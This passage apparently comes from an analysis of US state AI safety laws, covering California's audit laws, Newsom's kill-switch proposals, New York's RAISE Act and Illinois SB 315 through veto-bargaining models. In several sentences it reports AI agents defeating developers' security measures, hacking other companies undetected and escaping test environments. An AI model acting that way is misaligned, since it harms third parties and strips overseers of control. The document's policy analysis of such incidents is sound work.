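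California Attorney General Rob Bonta pursued the matter anyway. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, announced in August, and a subpoena served on OpenAI in late September. Bonta sued OpenAI in November, and his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety.

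Bonta did not need SB 53 to sue for public nuisance, a general legal claim much older than any AI statute. The state was therefore able to take a developer to court over unsafe conduct even though SB 53 contains no duty of care. But Bonta had to argue that an old doctrine covers the testing of AI models, whereas SB 1047 would have given him a duty written for that purpose.

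## Why did audits and the shutdown requirement return in 2026?

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors but do not require any developer to hire one. Over the next ten weeks, he ordered and then published proposals for compulsory audits and an emergency shutdown power, some of them stricter than the bill he had vetoed. A series of AI security incidents probably explains much of the change, although the audit bills were well advanced before the summer's incidents became public.

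### What the audit laws require

SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a class of approved auditors called independent verification organisations, which must show that they can assess the risks of AI systems. The Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for approving these organisations and procedures for suspending them by 1 January 2028. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an organisation accept payment from the company it assesses if the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each organisation must report annually to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and on funding changes relevant to its independence.

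AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, applies to AI auditors more generally. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the bill requires the agency to open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. A stricter earlier version barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit.

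SB 813 defines a covered AI audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A check on whether a developer follows the safety framework it published under SB 53 would probably qualify. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon might not, because it examines the model instead of the company's controls. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* describes a 2025 version of the registry that covered only audits required by a state statute. California had no such statute, so that registry would have had nothing to regulate until the Legislature passed one.

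Neither law requires frontier developers to undergo an audit. SB 813 states that it does not require anyone to hire a verification organisation or undergo a covered audit as a condition of developing or operating AI in California. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to the state's "new audit requirements," but these apply to the auditors and the agency. Illinois had gone further in July with a law that requires yearly audits of large developers.

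### From legal protection to a list of auditors

SB 813 began in 2025 as a bill to give careful AI developers some protection from lawsuits, a different approach from SB 1047's penalties for carelessness. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the first version let the Attorney General approve private organisations to certify AI models as safe. If a certified model later injured someone or damaged property, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff rebutted that presumption.

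| Version of SB 813 | Who approves the organisations | Their main task | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Attorney General | Certify models and applications | Court presumes reasonable care |
| January 2026 | New state commission | Carry out their own plans for reducing risk | No presumption |
| July 2026 | New state commission | Assess systems against advanced safety standards | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
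| Final law | Government Operations Agency | Assess the risks of AI systems | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's sponsor and describes the January version, which replaced the Attorney General's role with a commission. By July, the bill also had the commission writing the safety standards. The final law has no commission, and the agency approves auditors instead of setting standards for models. A developer can still tell a court that it passed an audit, but the court decides how much weight to give that.

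The AI companies were more favourable to audits than their trade associations were. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The committee lists neither company as a supporter or opponent of SB 813. In a June essay that the committee quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding rules that went "beyond transparency," including compulsory third-party tests and a power to block dangerous releases. In 2024 Anthropic had called for third-party testing but wanted industry, government and academics to try it out before the law set the standards.

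The Business Software Alliance's *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) opposed an earlier version of the registry bill. TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed SB 813 because California's standards might conflict with those of other states. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have enough expertise to set standards for every industry that uses AI. The final law met this objection by dropping the commission, though this does not prove that the Chamber caused the change.

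SB 53 lost its audit requirement in 2025, and so did bills on companion chatbots and on AI in health care. In a letter on AB 1405, the Chamber, TechNet and two other associations called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and said auditors needed certification and clear standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the lack of such a framework, more than a lack of interest, had kept lawmakers from requiring audits.

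The two 2026 laws address that objection by creating the framework first. This makes a later audit requirement easier to defend, although neither law includes one. But TechNet also opposed SB 813, which suggests that the lack of a framework was not its only reason for resisting compulsory audits.

### The executive order

Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September, nine days after signing the two laws. It cites apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that defeated their developers' security measures and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. The order names no company. It also says that some industry leaders had asked for slower development and stricter regulation.

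The order binds only the Government Operations Agency. The agency must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 requires, and set up the auditor registry by 1 December 2027, thirteen months early. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029. Both new deadlines fall after Newsom leaves office, and his successor could withdraw the order, which would restore the statutory dates.

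Newsom also gave the agency until 16 November 2026, just 59 days, to consult national experts and recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The Governor of California named four options that the recommendations had to address:

- stationing verification organisations inside the laboratories of large frontier developers, where they would carry out periodic audits
- having such organisations verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file
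- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to include recent cases in which developers lost control of a model

Most of these options are stronger versions of provisions in SB 1047, which did not put auditors on site or separately require ongoing outside checks that a shutdown would work. The fourth option would close the gap in SB 53 that the Hugging Face hack exposed.

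In 2024, Newsom asked his first expert group for an open-ended analysis of where the technology was heading, and the group took almost nine months to deliver its final report. In 2026, he listed specific measures and asked whether they were feasible and likely to work. Legislators could learn more from the second request because it showed which provisions he was willing to be associated with.

The new group consisted of Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, Rob Reich of Stanford, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive. Nelson, Reich and Goldman had all held federal technology posts.

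### What the November report recommends

Newsom's office published the agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Newsom summarised its main proposals in a press release, and *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost, gives further details. The table compares these proposals with the vetoed bill and with the law as it stood in early December 2026.

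| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Current law | November recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Developer's own protocol, subject to a duty of care | Developer's own published framework | Baseline standards set by the state for all AI companies |
| Audits | Yearly | None required | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | None | Developer must demonstrate it, and the state can order it in an emergency |
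| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent death or serious injury | Within 48 hours for critical incidents, with more kinds covered |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, and some contractors and advisers | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Contractors and former employees added |
| AI that designs its successors | No specific rule | No specific rule | Developers disclose the computing used, and the state can cap the practice |
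| Public computing cluster | A plan, if funded | A plan, if funded | A surcharge on the fees companies pay to auditors |

The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction, but state officials could not have ordered a shutdown themselves. The proposed baseline standards would also cover more companies than SB 1047 would have. They are the first response in this sequence to Newsom's 2024 complaint that smaller models could be dangerous too.

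The report also recommends that the state license verification organisations and consider assigning them to companies, instead of letting companies choose. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the work continues. SB 813 prohibits payment that depends on the result, but it does not stop a company from choosing a different auditor next time.

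None of the November recommendations is binding. The state does not yet have the "NEW: Emergency shutdown authority" that the press release announces. The executive order describes the four options as amendments to existing laws, so the Legislature would have to pass them. It would also have to pass the 48-hour deadline, the wider whistleblower protections and the power to cap AI systems that design their successors. For now, frontier developers have the same duties under SB 53 as before September.

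Legislators can introduce new bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, about a month before Newsom leaves office, so any bill is likely to reach his successor. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI audits, urged Newsom to call a special session or act under his existing powers.

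### Did the incidents change Newsom's mind?

The basic bargaining model does not easily explain why a governor who signed SB 53 would want a stricter law a year later. The status quo for any new bill is now SB 53. If the Legislature had passed the strictest bill Newsom would sign in 2025, SB 53 would already be stricter than his ideal point. Suppose his ideal point was 0.4 and SB 53 was at 0.5. He would then sign only bills between 0.3 and 0.5 and veto anything stricter than SB 53. If he wanted a stricter law in 2026, either SB 53 had been milder than he would have liked or something had changed since.

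Evidence that SB 53 worked less well than expected could have changed Newsom's position without changing his goals. Suppose the line measures how much protection a law gives the public, instead of how strict its text is. Newsom wants 0.4 and at first believes that SB 53 provides 0.5. Then OpenAI's models hack another company, SB 53 does not require a report, and he concludes that the law provides only 0.2. He now wants a stronger law and would sign one that provides up to 0.6.

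Newsom's statements and the content of his order fit this explanation. When he signed the audit laws, he said that "recent incidents" had reinforced the need for safeguards. Nine days later, he promised to speed up AI oversight "before it's too late," according to MyNewsLA's *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances ‘Kill Switch’* (2026). The order's loss-of-control reports and kill switch respond directly to models that escape from test environments. Its options omit the vetoed bill's checks on computing customers, which would not have prevented such an escape.

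The incidents explain the order better than they explain the audit laws. McNerney and Bauer-Kahan had introduced their bills in 2025, and the Senate had passed SB 813 by 31 votes to 7 before the Hugging Face hack. The Senate approved the final version on 30 August by 37 to 0. The incidents may have won over the remaining opponents, but the commission had also been removed from the bill by then, which made it easier to support.

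In the earlier illustration with three clauses, liability could return if the governor gained enough from having a law. In 2026, the audits and the shutdown requirement returned without liability. Neither the press release nor CalMatters lists a duty of care or new damages among the recommendations, so the incidents do not seem to have made every part of SB 1047 acceptable. Newsom may still have objected to liability more than to audits, or his experts may have thought that direct supervision would work better than lawsuits.

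### A last year and a wider audience

The 2026 bills do not fit the prediction of McCarty's reputation model that legislators concede less to a governor near the end of a term. SB 813 became milder as it moved through the Legislature, and the strongest proposals came from Newsom rather than from legislators.

Newsom's departure may also have made it easier for him to recommend compulsory audits, because the next governor will have to manage the long dispute they will cause with the industry over costs, trade secrets and standards. This would explain why he signed two modest laws and recommended much stronger ones within the same few months. The incidents, rather than his departure, explain why he chose AI and why he acted in September.

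Newsom's audience had also changed. In 2024 he voiced doubts about SB 1047 at a technology conference in his own state. In November 2026 he promoted the new recommendations in Washington as a model for legislation, and used the press release to accuse President Donald Trump of leaving AI companies to regulate themselves. CalMatters noted that many people expect Newsom to run for president. A candidate seeking national support could benefit from contrasting himself with Trump on AI safety, and a kill switch is easier to explain to voters than a liability rule.

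Industry opposition had also weakened. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but by August 2026 it was asking California to strengthen SB 53. Anthropic welcomed the November report for advancing the discussion of independent evaluation. On 6 December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that leading AI companies had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. If they keep to that agreement, a state audit requirement will cost them less than it would have in 2024, and a governor who supports one will face less resistance.

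These explanations are hard to separate because the incidents alarmed voters and companies as well as Newsom. A special session would be better evidence of his own views than the recommendations are, because he would have to negotiate the details and sign or veto the result himself instead of leaving both tasks to someone else.

Newsom vetoed the tough bill and signed the weaker one that followed. Stronger proposals came after that law, but the sequence is not leapfrogging, which requires the governor to veto the weak bill. In Ali and colleagues' model, Newsom's signature would have ended the bargaining. The model also doesn't let the vetoer make proposals, but Newsom then began making his own.

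### Did Newsom abandon his own standard?

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, accused Newsom of adopting "the exact framework he decried in 2024." It made this charge before the September executive order, about a different one issued on 30 March 2026. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) deals with the AI products that the state buys and uses. For example, it directs agencies to give employees access to vetted AI tools within 120 days. It also calls for new certifications for companies seeking state contracts, covering issues such as harmful bias and civil rights.

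R Street argued that the March order left its main terms undefined and treated every product alike, so that software for summarising meetings would face the same standards as software for predicting crime. Newsom had made a similar objection to SB 1047 in his veto message, where he criticised strict standards that ignored how a system was used. The comparison is partly fair, but the order sets conditions for state contractors, which a company can avoid by not selling to the state. SB 1047 would have applied to every covered developer, whether or not the state was a customer.

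The criticism fits the September order better in one respect, because auditors inside laboratories and a kill switch would apply to large frontier developers however their customers used the models. Newsom had objected to the same feature in SB 1047. If he still held that view in 2026, he did not apply it to these options.

His defence is better on evidence. In 2024 he wanted a law based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and by September 2026 he could point to an expert report and actual hacks. He also asked the agency to assess whether each option was feasible and likely to work. But two months was a short time for that assessment, and the veto message did not say how much evidence would be enough.

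### The next governor

Xavier Becerra, a Democrat and former state attorney general, takes office in January 2027. Before the November report appeared, his campaign's *Artificial Intelligence* had promised firm limits on harms that could arise when AI "accelerates dangerous capabilities or operates beyond human oversight," and a process that would include the industry without letting it take control. He also supported funding for CalCompute, the public computing cluster.

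Becerra welcomed the November recommendations, saying that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety" and that trust required "verification, not pinky promises." Lost Coast Outpost also quotes him promising prompt legislation on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority," his most specific commitments. His remarks on verification suggest that he favors compulsory audits, but he did not promise them, and he did not mention a duty of care.

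In Matthews's model, a governor who invites a strong bill is believable because one who wanted a weak law would gain nothing by inviting a strong one. Becerra was also speaking to voters and to the safety groups that had praised the report, so his words may reveal less about which bill he would sign than they would in the model. But legislators drafting a bill in 2027 will have a governor's view of the main provisions before they write the text, which Wiener said he did not have in 2024.

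## Does the pattern hold for other governors and other AI bills?

California's frontier bills involve one governor and one vetoed bill, so the effects of the veto cannot be separated from Newsom's own habits. New York and Illinois passed frontier AI laws under other governors. Newsom also vetoed two other AI bills in 2025 and signed bills on the same subjects a year later. In most of these cases the governor won some concession, but the provisions that survived varied, and Illinois passed the strictest audit rule without a veto.

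### What New York's legislature cut first

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores wrote New York's frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act. In its first version, from March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a yearly independent audit and protected whistleblowers. It set penalties of up to 5 percent of what a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, and up to 15 percent for later violations.

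The version that the New York State Senate and Assembly passed in June did not require audits or protect whistleblowers. Its maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. For a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing, the maximum for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million. The legislature made these cuts before the bill reached Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat.

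The June text still had a rule like SB 1047's central one. A large developer could not release a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the bill defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage.

### A rewrite in place of a veto

New York governors can bargain over a bill after the legislature has passed it. The governor agrees to sign in return for a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill that rewrites the new law. *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* (Bragg and Mellins, 2024) explains that the governor signs the original text with a memo listing the agreed changes, and the sponsors promise that both houses will pass them in the next session. Bragg and Mellins found that Hochul had amended about one in seven of the bills sent to her, twice her predecessor's rate, and vetoed about one in eight.

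New York's timetable favours the governor. By custom, the legislature holds a bill until the governor asks for it, which can be as late as December, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Hochul asked for the RAISE Act in early December 2025 and had until 19 December to decide.

Hochul crossed out the bill's original text and replaced it with wording almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reports that legislators understood this as a final offer, and its sources expected a veto if she did not change her position. Her office had taken the same approach in 2023, when it twice proposed sweeping changes to a bill on damages for bereaved families and refused to negotiate further. She vetoed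 the bill each time.

This time both sides made concessions, and Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. The next table compares the text passed in June with her proposal and the amended law, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026).

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal | Law from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with full duties | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
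| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Reportable incidents | Include thefts and control failures that show increased risk | Mostly those causing death or injury | Mostly those causing death or injury |
| Safety plan | "Reasonable protections" against critical harm | How the developer "approaches" risks | How it "handles" them, "in detail" |
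| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Hochul got nearly everything she asked for on coverage, the release ban and penalties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes reports that she preferred a flat $1 million penalty. The compromise set the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, about 7 percent of the way from her figure to the legislature's $30 million.

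The revenue threshold changed both how many companies the law covers and which ones. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) points out that many AI developers raise and spend billions while earning little, and that Chinese developers tend to have lower revenue. A company that spent $400 million on training but earned $200 million would have had the full duties under the June text, but under the amended law it has only the lighter duties that SB 53 sets for smaller developers.

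The sponsors' clearest success was the 72-hour deadline, which makes companies report sooner in New York than in California, but it covers about the same narrow set of events. The June text would have required a report when someone stole a model's weights in a way that showed an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law uses SB 53's definition, so companies normally don't have to report a theft that hurts nobody.

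The sponsors also won a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office can write regulations and consider further reporting and publication requirements, while in California the Legislature would have to pass another bill to make such changes. The office may prove to be the more important gain, although it depends on an agency that answers to the governor.

### What the governor gains by holding the pen

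Hochul's approval memo objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The rewrite partly meets that objection, since "unreasonable risk" is a vague standard and the law now lists ten subjects that a safety plan must cover. But its lower penalties and revenue threshold do not make the law more specific. New York legislators did not need to interpret the memo because Hochul had already given them the text she wanted, whereas California legislators who receive a veto message have to guess what text would satisfy the governor.

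The procedure also changes who makes the last offer. In the earlier example, the status quo is 0, the governor's ideal point is 0.4 and the legislature's is 1. Suppose the legislature misjudges the governor and passes a bill at 1, which she will not sign. In California she vetoes it, and the next year the legislature, now knowing her limit, sends a bill at 0.8. In New York she can write the next text herself, and she would prefer 0.4.

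Legislators can still refuse and try again the next year. If there is a 30 percent chance that the bill never returns, refusing leaves them an average of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.44 from their ideal point. They would reject 0.4, which is 0.6 away, and accept 0.56 or more, so the governor offers 0.56. If that chance were 50 percent or higher, they would accept 0.4. In both cases, the governor does better than with a veto followed by a bill at 0.8.

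The RAISE Act negotiations looked much like this. Hochul opened with a copy of SB 53, legislators refused it, and she conceded a little. In the illustration, legislators can turn down any rewrite if the original bill is at 0.8 or below, because the governor prefers signing it to vetoing it. But they have to know her limit to do this, and State Senator Brad Hoylman-Sigal told Bragg and Mellins that the governor's office and the legislature have "very little" discussion of bills during the session. Richard Gottfried, a former Assembly member, gave the practical reason that the governor's staff could spend their whole lives negotiating bills that never pass.

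An override was not a serious alternative. Cozen O'Connor's *New York Note* (2025) says the Senate no longer had the two-thirds majority it would need. Democrats had held veto-proof majorities in the three previous sessions and never used them.

The governor takes a risk too, because she signs first. MultiState notes that no law obliges the legislature to pass the agreed changes, though no legislature has gone back on such a deal. According to Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), the original bill remains the law until the governor signs the amendment. The RAISE Act's original text was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates her signature on the amendment to 27 March, so the stricter version was formally in force for eight days. Legislators keep such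 promises, probably because the governor will decide on all their other bills.

The deal avoided a veto and a second year of drafting, but it did not make regulation start much sooner. The amendment postponed the law's effective date to 1 January 2027. If Hochul had vetoed the bill and signed a successor in December 2026 with the original 90-day delay, that law would have taken effect in March 2027.

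A chapter amendment may also make it harder to restore what the governor removed. Bragg and Mellins report advocates' complaint that supporters lose momentum once part of a bill is law. In 2023 Hochul's office negotiated the public database out of a law on the ownership of limited liability companies. Reinvent Albany, a group that campaigns for open government, would have preferred a veto, which would have shown the public what had happened. New York Focus' *Here’s Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025) quotes the group's director as saying that a veto two years later had in effect destroyed the law. Hoylman-Sigal disagreed about the tactic, arguing that a sponsor can take the partial law and return for the rest. It is not yet clear from the RAISE Act which view is right for AI bills.

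### Illinois: a stricter duty and no veto

Illinois passed the kind of audit rule that New York's legislature had cut and that Wiener had dropped from SB 53. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor the unredacted documents and publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The penalties are the same as New York's.

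Illinois's audit clause closely follows the one in the first version of the RAISE Act, including the assessment of how the company empowers its senior compliance staff. The RAISE clause resembled the one in SB 1047. The idea therefore survived Newsom's veto and passed in a third state less than two years later. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that New York also requires a single audit, but neither the June text nor the amended law contains one.

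LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House in May 2026. Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed the bill on 6 July, ten days after receiving it.

Pritzker could have tried to change the bill with an amendatory veto. Article IV, section 9 of the state constitution, reproduced by FindLaw, lets an Illinois governor return a bill with specific recommendations. A majority of the members of each house can accept the changes, and the bill becomes law once the governor certifies that they match the recommendations. Three-fifths of each house can instead enact the original text. If legislators do neither, the bill dies, as NPR Illinois (2003) explains.

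Like a chapter amendment, this power lets the governor write the final offer. But the Illinois governor makes the offer publicly, and the changes take effect with the rest of the bill, so nobody has to trust a promise about the next session. The legislature can also restore its original text somewhat more easily, since an override takes three-fifths of the vote instead of two-thirds. SB 315 had passed with far more than three-fifths.

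Pritzker did not use his amendatory veto, so his signature is better evidence of his views than a California governor's would be. A governor who can only accept or reject a bill may sign it despite disliking its audits. Pritzker could have returned SB 315 with the audits removed and asked legislators to approve the change by a simple majority, so he probably did not object to them strongly. But he may have expected legislators to override him. They may also have anticipated his views while drafting, in which case the amendatory veto influenced the bill even though he did not use it.

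The audit requirement was new, but the duties it covered were modest, which helps explain why it passed so easily. The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has the required documents and follows its own safety framework. SB 1047's auditor would have checked compliance with a law that imposed a duty of care and banned unreasonably risky releases. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape SB 315, told Dougherty that a company could do everything its framework promised, pass the audit, and still release something risky.

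Most of those duties were also no longer new to the companies, because SB 53 was already in force and New York's law was to follow. Developers needed frameworks and reporting systems whatever Illinois did. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard. OpenAI, which supported the bill along with Anthropic, told a Senate committee that aligned state laws could set a national direction. In bargaining terms, other states' laws had changed the status quo for the companies, though not for Illinois.

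TechNet objected, as it had in California, that auditors lacked agreed standards and certification. Illinois legislators passed the audit requirement anyway, leaving about a year and a half before the first audits. An audit law can therefore pass without an established auditing industry. TechNet's objection may have been stronger in 2025, when fewer companies accepted audits.

### Automated decisions at work

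In California, Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025. The bill, by Jerry McNerney, would have regulated employers' use of automated systems to make decisions about workers and required employers to notify workers in writing before using one. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that unregulated use could do harm, but objected that the notices would burden even businesses using harmless tools and that the bill's restrictions were too broad. He also wanted to see how well the state's new privacy regulations worked before adding a law.

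McNerney returned with SB 947, which Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) describe in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* as focused on discipline and dismissal. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system for either decision. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer must notify the worker when announcing the decision. The worker can also ask which personal data the system used. Employers may not use these systems to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then punish them for it.

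This change addresses the complaint about notices well. A company that uses software to arrange shifts no longer has to warn its staff in advance, and the notice goes to people affected by a decision. SB 7's ban on dismissal by software alone survived, and Tobey and colleagues say no other state has one.

Newsom's other objections to SB 7 did not stop him from signing SB 947 on 30 September 2026. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 for its "overly broad definitions or undefined standards," much the same criticism that he had made of SB 7. He also signed before the state had much chance to assess the privacy regulations on automated decisions, since businesses did not have to comply with them until January 2027.

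Newsom may have signed SB 947 for reasons beyond the concession on notices. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents the bill as part of a package of worker protections, following an executive order in May on job losses from AI. The subject had become more important to Newsom, or at least to how he presented himself, in the year between the two bills.

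### Children and chatbots

Newsom also vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025. The bill, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom supported the aim but warned that the restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a ban on minors using the technology. He promised to work on another bill in 2026. He also signed SB 243, a milder law on companion chatbots.

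The objection was a reasonable reading of the text. A developer can make a harmful answer rare, but it is much harder to show that a general-purpose chatbot is incapable of giving one. A cautious company might have shut out all minors to avoid being sued.

On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed several child-safety laws, including SB 1119, which amends SB 243. Operators of companion chatbots must now assess the risks to children, reduce them, verify users' ages and undergo independent child-safety audits. The law also sets default limits on how long a child can chat, so it assumes that children can use the products. It replaced a test that companies might have been unable to pass with steps they can take. The stated reason for this veto predicted the next text better than the reasons for the other two Californian vetoes did.

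SB 1119 is softer than AB 1064 in some respects, but it added the audits. It also lets a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, sue the operator. AB 1064 contained a similar right to sue, and so did SB 243, which Newsom signed on the day he vetoed AB 1064. WilmerHale found no comparable right in the other AI and privacy bills of the 2026 session.

Newsom therefore did not reject every liability provision in an AI bill. Unlike a penalty for a catastrophe that has never happened, a lawsuit over a chatbot's treatment of one child has an identifiable victim and is a kind of claim courts are used to. A company also stands to lose less money in a single case. Any of these differences could explain why liability survived here and disappeared from the frontier bills.

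### A ballot measure as a second route

California citizens can propose laws and put them to a statewide vote, and the governor cannot veto the result. Wiener did not use this option after SB 1047, but within weeks of the AB 1064 veto, the children's advocacy group that had sponsored the bill, Common Sense Media, proposed a ballot measure on the same subject. OpenAI then proposed a rival measure, and in January 2026 the two organisations combined their proposals.

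A credible ballot measure can lead a governor to sign a bill they would otherwise veto. The governor at 0.4 in the earlier example would ordinarily sign anything up to 0.8. Suppose that if no bill passes, voters will decide on a measure at 1.2, which has an even chance of winning. A veto would then leave policy at either 0 or 1.2, which is on average 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 from the governor's ideal point. The governor will therefore sign any bill up to 1. The measure can have this effect without passing or even reaching the ballot.

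The threat of a ballot measure works only if its backers can drop the measure in return for a bill. California lets them withdraw a measure until it qualifies for the ballot, which in 2026 meant late June. Newsom signed SB 1119 in September, too late for his signature to remove a measure from that year's ballot. If the threat mattered, it was probably earlier, while legislators and companies were negotiating the text.

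OpenAI gained a say in the ballot measure's contents by joining the campaign, which made the measure a less frightening alternative to a bill for the industry. That it joined suggests it took the threat seriously. But Newsom had promised a new bill in his veto message, before anyone proposed a measure, and he had accepted a right to sue in SB 243. The 2026 laws might have looked much the same without the ballot campaign.

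### What five cases can establish

The table sets these cases beside the frontier bills.

| Bill | Governor's decision | Stated objection | Main change | Objection met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, then SB 53 | Veto in 2024, signature in 2025 | Coverage by size; too little evidence | Duty of care, audits and shutdown dropped | Evidence yes, coverage no |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signature in return for a rewrite, 2025 | Duties not specific enough | Release ban dropped, penalties cut | Partly |
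| Illinois SB 315 | Signature in 2026 | None | None after passage | Not applicable |
| SB 7, then SB 947 | Veto in 2025, signature in 2026 | Notices and restrictions too broad; wait for new rules | Notice only after a decision | Notices yes, the rest mostly no |
| AB 1064, then SB 1119 | Veto in 2025, signature in 2026 | Might ban minors from using chatbots | Risk assessments and audits replace the test for access | Yes |

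The governor signed a successor to each of the three vetoed bills, and each successor included something he had asked for. As with the federal vetoes, this is weak evidence of a general rule, because the table leaves out vetoed bills that never returned. Even a random sample of three would leave the rate of concessions very uncertain. If only 37 percent of successor bills contained a concession, all three bills in a random sample would still contain one about 5 percent of the time.

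Hochul copied SB 53, and Illinois legislators adapted the California and New York laws, so the three frontier laws are closer to local versions of one text than to three independent cases. Newsom issued all three vetoes, and all three governors are Democrats whose party controls the legislature.

Even a few cases can disprove a universal claim. Illinois shows that an audit requirement can become law without a prior veto, and SB 1119 shows that a right to sue can survive a veto. The workplace and chatbot bills show that the next text can be fairly predictable from a veto message. In both cases, Newsom named a specific burden that a drafter could remove while keeping the bill's purpose, but his message on SB 1047 gave no such clear instruction.

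## Does veto bargaining explain the California sequence better than its rivals?

Newsom vetoed three AI bills and later signed a successor to each. In the bargaining models, this happens because the legislature learns what the governor will accept. But a legislature might also pass a bill because it wants a veto, and a later bill might be milder because of lobbying, expert advice or events in Washington. These explanations lead to different predictions for California.

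### A veto as a trap for the governor

The main rival theory comes from Groseclose and McCarty (2000), in *The Politics of Blame*. In their model, often called the blame game, a legislature and an executive know each other's preferences exactly, but voters are unsure how extreme the executive is. The executive wants to look moderate to voters, while the legislature wants to make the executive look extreme. The legislature therefore sometimes sends a bill it knows the executive will veto, even though both sides would prefer an available compromise to the status quo.

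Suppose the status quo is at 0 and the governor's ideal point is 0.25. Voters want a fairly strict law. They think there is a 10% chance that the governor is at 0.25 and a 90% chance that he is at 0.6, so on average they place him at 0.565. A veto would reveal his real position, which is 0.315 further from theirs than they had thought. If he signs a compromise, they keep their original view.

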